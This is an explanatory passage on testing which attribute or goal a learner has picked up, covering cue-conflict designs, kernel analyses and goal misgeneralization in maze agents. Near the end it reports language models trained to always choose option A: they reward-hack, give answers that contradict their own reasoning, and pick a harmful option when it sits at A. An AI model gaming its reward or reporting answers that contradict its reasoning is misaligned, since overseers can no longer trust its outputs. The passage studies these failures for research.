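Under *cue conflict*, every dax is a green diamond and every fep is a purple circle, so the learner can sort them perfectly by colour or by shape. Under *zero shot*, every training object is a diamond, and the test object has a shape the learner has never seen. *Partial exposure* adds purple circles to the training diamonds, so the learner has seen both colours and both shapes, but never a green circle. The green circle is a held-out combination, like the yellow square missing from a three-by-three grid.

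Three simple rules are worth comparing.

| Rule | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Answer for a green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green things are daxes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Dax |
| Diamonds are daxes | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fep |
| Only green diamonds are daxes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fep |

Purple diamonds rule out sorting by shape, and only the cue-conflict test leaves them out. Without them, "dax" counts as correct only because the designer had colour in mind. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze would face the same kind of choice if the maze later contained a line that wasn't yellow and a yellow object that wasn't a line.

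Partial exposure has a right answer only for a learner that prefers single-attribute rules, because the rule "only green diamonds are daxes" also fits all the training data. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to answer "dax", since shape adds nothing to what colour already explains.

### Two measures of bias

*Rule-based* generalization uses the fewest attributes needed to fit the training data. *Similarity-based* generalization, which Dasgupta and colleagues call exemplar-based, compares all of a new object's attributes with those of remembered examples.

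A green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and its shape with the purple circle. If both are in the training set, a learner that compares objects by similarity is torn between "dax" and "fep". The purple diamond doesn't help, because it has nothing in common with a green circle. Under zero shot there is no purple circle, so the same learner answers "dax". A rule-based learner answers "dax" under both zero shot and partial exposure. The two measures are therefore

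feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, for a learner that always follows shape, to 0.5, for one that always follows colour.

In one experiment, a small LSTM had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant attribute was the word "film", which occurs in about half the reviews and equally often in both classes. The test reviews all contained "film" and shared one sentiment. In both the cue-conflict and partial-exposure conditions, "film" had appeared in training only in reviews with the opposite sentiment.

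| Training set | Accuracy on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The feature-level bias is 0.197 − 0.5 = −0.303. When the word and the sentiment conflicted, the network followed the word about four times out of five. The exemplar bias is 0.84 − 0.301 = 0.539.

The second number mixes the two biases. A similarity-based learner with no preference between the attributes would score about 50% under partial exposure, giving an exemplar bias of only 0.34. The network's figure is higher because the word was also easier for it to learn. Its cue-conflict score already includes the preference for the word, so it is a better baseline for partial exposure. Compared with that baseline, evidence that the word was irrelevant raised accuracy by only about 10 points.

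Feature-level bias depends on the learner as well as on the attributes. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment to shallow features such as punctuation when the examples in the prompt were consistent with either. An instruction could shift such preferences but did not always overcome strong ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks can favour a less predictive attribute if it is more readily available in the input.

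Vision researchers often use cue conflict to test whether a network relies on shape or texture, showing it images that give one object the texture of another. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that one of the two cues is often hard to recognise. When networks could choose any label, they identified the shape in 4% of the standard images and the texture in 21%. The usual score also uses only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

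*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that a conflict test shows which cue a network follows, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on either cue. Averages can also mislead, because a feature-level bias of zero could mean that no trained network favours either feature, or that half of them always follow colour and half always follow shape.

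### Better results after dropping a combination

Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of labels, such as "male" and "high cheekbones". Partial exposure never did significantly better than zero shot, and for some pairs it did much worse. The exemplar bias varied with the feature-level bias, but the fitted line still showed some exemplar bias where the feature-level bias was zero. Larger networks were no better or worse in this respect.

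Blond men are rare in CelebA, which makes them a natural held-out combination. The table gives a small network's accuracy on them.

| Task | Trained on the other three combinations | One combination dropped | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person male? | 60.22 ± 7.27% | 75.12 ± 3.09% | Blond women |
| Is this person blond? | 49.78 ± 3.76% | 68.16 ± 3.34% | Men who are not blond |

With three combinations, every blond person in training is a woman, so blond hair is a clue that the answer to "male?" is no. Dropping the blond women removes that clue, which helps the network with blond men. But the network may well do worse on blond women, because it has never trained on them.

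This seems to contradict the evidence that more varied training data help. The results probably differ because each attribute here has only two values, so adding a third combination to the training data makes the irrelevant attribute a strong clue to the answer.

### Is it just correlation?

Under partial exposure, circles are always feps, so shape is correlated with the class, whereas shape doesn't vary under zero shot. The drop in accuracy might therefore depend only on the strength of the correlation.

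Write π₀ for the share of feps that are circles and π₁ for the share of daxes that are circles. With equal numbers of feps and daxes, the correlation between being a circle and being a fep is

ρ = ½(π₀ − π₁) / √(β(1 − β)), where β = ½(π₀ + π₁)

Partial exposure has π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0, which gives a correlation of 0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58. A training set with π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25 has the same correlation, 0.2875 / √(0.5375 × 0.4625) ≈ 0.58.

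| Share of the training set | Partial exposure | Same correlation, different mix |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamonds | 50% | 37.5% |
| Green circles | 0% | 12.5% |
| Purple diamonds | 25% | 8.75% |
| Purple circles | 25% | 41.25% |

On the face images, networks trained on the second mix did about as well on the test combination as zero-shot networks. The same correlation can therefore lead to different behaviour, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that correlation alone can't explain exemplar bias.

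The conclusion is right, but the second mix contains the test combination, so that combination is no longer unseen. Every other mix with this correlation must also include some green circles, because without them π₁ is zero and the formula reduces to ρ = √(π₀ / (2 − π₀)), which equals 0.58 only when π₀ is 0.5. The comparison does show that having no examples of a combination matters in a way that a correlation can't measure.

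### Why the extra examples hurt

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out both cases for kernel models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Count "dax" as +1 and "fep" as −1. Let the similarity be 1 between identical objects, s between objects that share one attribute, and 0 between objects that share none. If the model represents colour and shape entirely separately, s is 0.5. The more it represents "green diamond" as a single unit, the lower s becomes. For the green circle, the model's output is

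zero shot: s / (1 − s)

partial exposure: 2s² / (1 − 2s²)

| s | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Under partial exposure, the green circle is equally similar to the green diamond and the purple circle, so the two would cancel out if their weights were equal in size. Training on the purple diamond makes the weights unequal. The purple diamond shares its shape with the green diamond and pulls the output for the green diamond towards the wrong label, so the green diamond needs a larger weight to compensate. The purple circle needs a smaller weight because the purple diamond already pulls its output towards the right label. When s is 0.4, the weights are about 1.59 and −0.41, and the output for the green circle is 0.4 × (1.59 − 0.41) ≈ 0.47.

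The output is positive whenever s is above zero, so this model's answer is always "dax". But when the output is small, noise or a bias toward shape could easily reverse the answer. This may have happened in the film-review network, where the irrelevant attribute was easier to learn.

Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute the weaker output to a shortcut, since sorting by shape gets two of the three training examples right. They also prove that s approaches zero in extremely deep networks with random weights and a common type of unit, so these networks work like lookup tables. Image networks followed the pattern the theory predicted on two related tasks, though its numerical predictions were inaccurate.

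### What is different in gSCAN

A learner that can't see shape would score 100% under partial exposure. In gSCAN, an agent looking for "the yellow square" without seeing shape would score only about 60%, because the instruction makes both attributes relevant. Success under partial exposure is evidence that a learner ignored an irrelevant attribute, but showing that an agent combined two relevant attributes requires a test like gSCAN's.

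gSCAN's closest match to partial exposure is the split that withholds pushing size-3 squares, which an agent can also pass by ignoring shape. But its training includes pushing both light and heavy squares, so shape is a much weaker clue there than under partial exposure.

An instruction can also change which attributes matter. Colour matters for "the yellow square" but not for "the square", so an agent can't learn to always ignore it. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a context signal determines which of two features gives the class. In the hardest test, training omits every case where the first feature indicates class 2 and the second indicates class 1.

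| Classes indicated by the two features | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 (held out) | 2 | 1 |

A network that ignores both features and gives the context's number as its answer is right in two-thirds of the training cases and wrong in every test case. Three kinds of image network scored below chance on this test. They scored above chance when training omitted fewer of these cases, which made the context a weaker clue.

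### Rules from training, similarity from context

A transformer can learn a task by changing its weights during training or by using examples in its input. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses partial exposure to compare the two. Each object was a list of numbers in two halves, designed to be equally easy to learn.

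When the transformer learned the three combinations in training, it gave the rule-based answer for the fourth in all ten runs. When the combinations appeared only in its input, it split its answers equally between the two labels that a similarity-based learner would consider. A third label was also available, so this was not random guessing. After training on sequences that required the rule-based answer, the transformer also gave that answer when the combinations appeared only in its input.

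The result for learning in training differs from the film and face results, where networks also learned through their weights. This may be because Chan's two attributes were equally easy to learn and had little noise. Then, even if the right label scored only slightly higher, as in the kernel example, the transformer would answer correctly every time. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't prove that it had stopped using the irrelevant attribute.

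Chan and colleagues also tested language models with words. A model read that a red triangle is "hib" and a blue square is "fep", and had to name a blue triangle. With only these two examples, the test is a cue conflict. If the model also reads that a red square is "hib", colour is the relevant attribute and the answer is "fep". If the red square is "fep" instead, shape is relevant and the answer is "hib".

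The researchers measured how much more often a model followed the relevant attribute than it did under cue conflict. This comparison removes the effect of any prior preference for colour or shape. A model with 70 billion parameters followed the relevant attribute more often for both colour and shape. The effect was weaker with 7 billion parameters and almost absent with 1 billion. Large-scale training on text had apparently taught the biggest model, to some extent, to look for rules in its input.

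Later studies support the contrast for transformers trained from scratch. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained transformers to compare neighbours in a ranking of seven images, then tested them on images further apart. Transformers that had learned a fixed ranking in their weights could compare the distant images. Those that had to read a new ranking from each input mostly matched and copied pairs they had been shown, unless training included distant pairs or began with a different task that required a linear relationship.

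The evidence from pretrained models is less clear. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models classified pairs of numbers. Fine-tuning, or further training of the weights, made their internal representations collapse into two groups, one for each label, which fits the idea that learning in weights discards irrelevant attributes. Learning from context kept more detail about the inputs, and with few examples the models tended to extend a pair's label to new pairs that shared one of its numbers. Both methods reached similar accuracy.

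*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* also found that models with similar accuracy generalized in quite different ways. It tested six models that make predictions about tables of data from examples in their input. Their early layers tended to rely more on similarity than their deeper layers did.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning a language model on a dataset with putting the dataset in the model's input. In one test, the data described fictional celebrities, always giving the name first, and the model had to find the name from the description. It scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning but nearly perfectly with the whole dataset in its input. Putting the data in the input also worked better in a preliminary test on held-out combinations of rules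 for an invented procedure, especially with few examples.

These tasks measure how flexibly a model reuses what it has learned, not whether it ignores an irrelevant attribute. They are still good evidence against assuming that a pretrained model will learn rules from fine-tuning but only similarities from its input. None of these later studies repeated the colour-and-shape prompts on a current language model.

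## Can these tests reveal which goal an agent has learned?

An agent told to "walk to the yellow square" has made a mistake if it walks to a yellow circle. Without an instruction, the same walk could be what the agent learned to do. The experimenter then has to infer the goal from the agent's choices, and several goals may fit all the behavior that was rewarded in training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity formally. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. More training of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity, and neither can watching the agent on more boards of the same kind.

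Testing an agent on different boards can help reveal which goal it has learned. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Reward functions that differ only in their units lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Any two that differ in other ways lead to different behaviour in some environment, and an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few to tell them apart. But the proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which a network trained on a narrow set of boards may not do.

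### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then placed it in mazes with a red line, which matched the original goal's shape, and a yellow gem, which matched its colour. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

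If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, then going to yellow things instead is goal misgeneralization. The agent could still find its way through a maze, so it didn't lack ability. The reward was correct on every training level, but it fitted "go to yellow things" as well as it fitted "go to lines".

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and cast doubt on two obvious readings of the result, that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things and that such agents generally prefer colour to shape.

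The original maze had a flaw. The agent sees a shrunken image, and in a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking removed the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent therefore often had no visible red line to choose.

The simplified maze is a five-by-five grid with objects in pure colours. It has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. The experiments included over 1,000 trained agents, and those within an experiment differed only in the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes.

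The measure of ability was the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for random moves. The measure of preference was the share of 1,000 test levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When one object was invisible, this happened in about 20% of levels, so an agent that always heads for the same object would score only about 80%.

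Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The seed alone could therefore determine whether an agent seemed to follow colour or shape.

### Colour channels

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid alone. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

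| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. When the choice is between a green line and the gem, it sees both, but it should go to the line, which looks just like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite in each test. Either agent can therefore seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

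To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over a red line. The first preference accounts for a little over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

The researchers conclude that the misgeneralization comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. But an agent that sees both objects in the green channel and picks the green line must also be using something else, probably shape. "A line in the green channel" may describe its goal better than "yellow" or "line".

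Some results remain unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it valued lines most and green second. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

Another 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one agent in 500 learns an unusual goal, an experimenter would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

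A conflict test compares attributes that people find natural, but an agent may divide up the same image differently, so the feature it uses may not be what the experimenter calls "colour". Testing with several colours, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, can expose this mismatch, which the original pair of objects could not.

### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader version of the test. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and trained some of them on a second goal object in a later stage. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes absent from training. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

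Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the original yellow-line result. But the preference varied with the shape used in training. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. The two studies used different networks, objects and colours, so the reversal has several possible causes.

The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score V and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

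P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's object pairs predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Consistency alone doesn't establish that an agent has the goal an experimenter would name, because an agent that responds to the amount of red in an image would also rank objects consistently.

Earlier goals also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The list of candidate goals therefore has to cover the agent's whole training history. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so they can't say how much a new seed would change any particular result.

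### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a yellow square. Every training board has one yellow square in the north-east corner and no other object. Four goals the agent might have learned are "yellow", "square", "yellow and square" and "the usual place". The table shows where each goal would lead the agent on boards where the north-east corner is empty.

| Objects on the test board | "Yellow" | "Square" | "Yellow and square" | "The usual place" |
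|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yellow square | Yellow square | Yellow square | Yellow square | Empty corner |
| B: yellow circle, red square | Yellow circle | Red square | Neither object | Empty corner |
| C: yellow square, yellow circle | Either | Yellow square | Yellow square | Empty corner |
| D: yellow square, red square | Yellow square | Either | Yellow square | Empty corner |
| E: red circle | No object | No object | No object | Empty corner |

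Board A tests only for "the usual place". Board B is the conflict test, and it separates all four goals if the agent behaves as predicted. But an agent that reaches neither object on B may have the goal "yellow and square", or it may be lost. Boards C and D help distinguish these cases, because only an agent with that goal should reliably choose the yellow square on both.

Board E tests a fifth candidate, "go to any object", which also fits the training data because no board had a second object.

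An agent might also value yellow and square separately and add the two values. For example, yellow might be worth 1, square 2, and reaching nothing 0, with probabilities proportional to exp(value), as in Brown and Young's model.

| Board | First object | Second object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yellow circle, 24% | Red square, 67% | 9% |
| C | Yellow square, 84% | Yellow circle, 11% | 4% |
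| D | Yellow square, 71% | Red square, 26% | 4% |

If accidental contacts keep even a full preference from measuring above about 80%, this agent would be hard to distinguish from a "yellow and square" agent on C and D. The two differ clearly on B, because a "yellow and square" agent should reach either object there only by accident.

Brown and Young's results don't settle which description fits real agents better. Their best model adds up the values of single features and beats a version with terms for pairs of features. But the best model also included the influence of one feature on another, and the version with pairs didn't. When both models left this influence out, the one with terms for pairs fit better than the additive one.

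### Which training boards would have removed which goals?

The experimenter can also change training so that fewer goals are consistent with it. In the next table, reaching a wrong object ends the episode without reward, and the yellow square stays in its usual corner unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Change to training | Goals that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | All four |
| Yellow square in random places | "Yellow", "square", "yellow and square" |
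| Yellow circle added elsewhere, unrewarded | "Square", "yellow and square", "the usual place" |
| Red square added elsewhere, unrewarded | "Yellow", "yellow and square", "the usual place" |
| All three changes | "Yellow and square" |
| Some boards with a rewarded red square in the usual corner instead | "Square", "the usual place" |

The last row matters if the designer wanted squares of any colour. Unrewarded red squares would then teach the wrong goal.

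These changes work only if the new boards are common enough. If 1% of boards have a yellow circle, an agent that goes to either yellow object at random loses only 0.5% of its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the share of boards that separate two goals is smaller than the shortfall in reward allowed in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as good enough.

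One proposed method chooses training boards by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward on that board. The agent in the example has a regret of 0.5 on every board with a yellow circle, so the method would keep selecting those boards however rare they are. In gridworlds, the method made goal misgeneralization less common but didn't always prevent it. It requires a designer who can build such boards and reward the right behaviour on them.

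The number of boards needed seems to depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, and the agents learned to run to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze where cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

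### Lessons from the instruction benchmarks

Competing distractors matter as much here as they do in gSCAN. If a test board contains a yellow square and nothing else yellow or square, success is consistent with three of the four goals. Boards C and D each add an object that would attract an agent with a simpler goal.

Recognition and navigation also need separate checks. On the gSCAN benchmark, researchers could tell the agent where its target was, but here that would amount to telling the agent its goal. They can still move the agent's starting point. If the agent reaches the yellow circle when it starts from the east but stops halfway when it starts from the north, the problem is probably the route.

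The dispute over ReaSCAN's C2 split also applies here. Models failed C2 by following a reading that their training allowed, and an agent that goes to the yellow gem does the same. The result indicates what the agent tends to learn, but it isn't evidence that the agent couldn't learn the intended goal.

Adding distractors to training carries a risk of its own, since an agent may learn to avoid an object that it has seen only as a non-target. This is one possible reason for the gSCAN baseline's below-chance score on "red square". Brown and Young's model shows how it could happen without instructions. In a simplified form, where features don't influence each other, one training step with a yellow square as the goal and a yellow circle as the distractor changes the feature values in these proportions:

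- square: 1 − P(goal)
- circle: −P(distractor)
- yellow: 1 − P(goal) − P(distractor) = P(neither)

If the agent currently reaches the goal 60% of the time, the distractor 30% and neither 10%, then square gains 0.4, yellow gains 0.1 and circle loses 0.3. The distractor works as the designer intended, because square now gains much more than yellow. But the agent also learns to avoid circles. If it later chooses a red square over a yellow circle, the experimenter can't tell how much of that comes from seeking squares and how much from avoiding circles. Adding a yellow cylinder to the tests would help, provided cylinders were never distractors in training.

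### The same design with language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always in the same place, option A. "Choose the correct answer" and "choose A" therefore earned the same reward. They then shuffled the options.

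Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. The same model trained with shuffled options got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same ambiguous training led to different results in different models.

The models also wrote out their reasoning, which gives a separate check of their ability. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the correct answer and then chose a wrong option, usually A. The rate of such cases was 66% when a language model judged the reasoning, but 19% when only the final number in the reasoning was compared with the correct answer. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both rates were far higher than the corresponding rates after training with shuffled options (6% and 0%).

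The researchers also tested a choice between a harmful option and honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. If the harmful option had always been option A, the model would have seemed to prefer harm. The test used a single prompt sampled 50 times per condition, so it shows why swapping positions is useful better than it measures the model's values.

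Further training with shuffled options removed the habit of choosing A unevenly. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of questions from a small test of other subjects. An experimenter who tested only on maths could have missed this.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, would pursue anything besides its stated goal of reaching a square in a gridworld. The model was attracted to a key although there was no door to open. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and in 67.3% of runs when two routes were equally short and one passed the key. The second figure is only moderately above the 50% expected from an agent indifferent to the key. The prompt explained what keys were for, and the model's training text surely included many examples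 of useful keys, so the experiment can't show where the attraction came from.

### Is it a different goal or a failure to recognise the object?

An agent may ignore a red square because it can't detect it, rather than because it wants something yellow. The vanishing lines in the original maze show that this is a realistic possibility. Placing a red square alone on a board doesn't distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that wants yellow things has no reason to approach it either.

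Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and its goal from the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the board. A similar probe could check whether a maze agent represents the red square. If it does, poor vision becomes a less likely explanation, although a network can represent an object without using that information to choose its actions.

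An agent that can't see the square and one that has learned to pursue yellow both go to the yellow object, so the distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour on similar boards. It matters for fixing the problem, because sharper images could help the first agent but would probably do little for the second.

### What if the object has no place in the learned goal?

A goal learned from yellow squares may not cover red circles or green gems. If it doesn't, making the agent choose between two unfamiliar objects could reveal very little about its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some of their agents stepped on lines of an unfamiliar colour less often than they would have by accident, and suggest that these agents may have mistaken the lines for walls.

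Brown and Young recorded "neither" as an outcome, which avoids treating every result as a preference. Their agents typically didn't pursue most objects. Held-out combinations also reduce the problem. If the agent has seen red things and squares separately in training, a red square is a new pairing of familiar values, whereas a green gem may be new in every respect.

Hill and colleagues used familiar values in this way in their task without language, but the agent learned from the first reward of each episode which object to collect. That task tests whether an agent can pick up a new goal quickly, not which goal it already has.

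### Do results from small worlds transfer?

The specific findings may not apply beyond these mazes. Pure red and green objects are rare elsewhere, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour and shape. The agents' preference also reversed between their maze and Brown and Young's, which is another reason not to expect a universal preference for either attribute.

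The design itself transfers better, as the experiment with option A shows. But a pretrained language model has had many other chances to learn goals and habits, so an experimenter can't list all the candidates by looking only at the final stage of training.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will choose in a new environment, even when its goal is known. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far, but they lead to opposite treatment choices for these patients.

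The same problem affects "the usual place". An agent that can see only part of the board may go to the north-east corner because the corner is its goal, or because its goal is a yellow square and it has learned that one is usually there. Showing it the yellow square somewhere else at the start would separate the two explanations. Bellot and colleagues' result also suggests that predictions are more reliable when the new condition was already common in the observed behaviour, so test boards should resemble the situations where people will use the agent.
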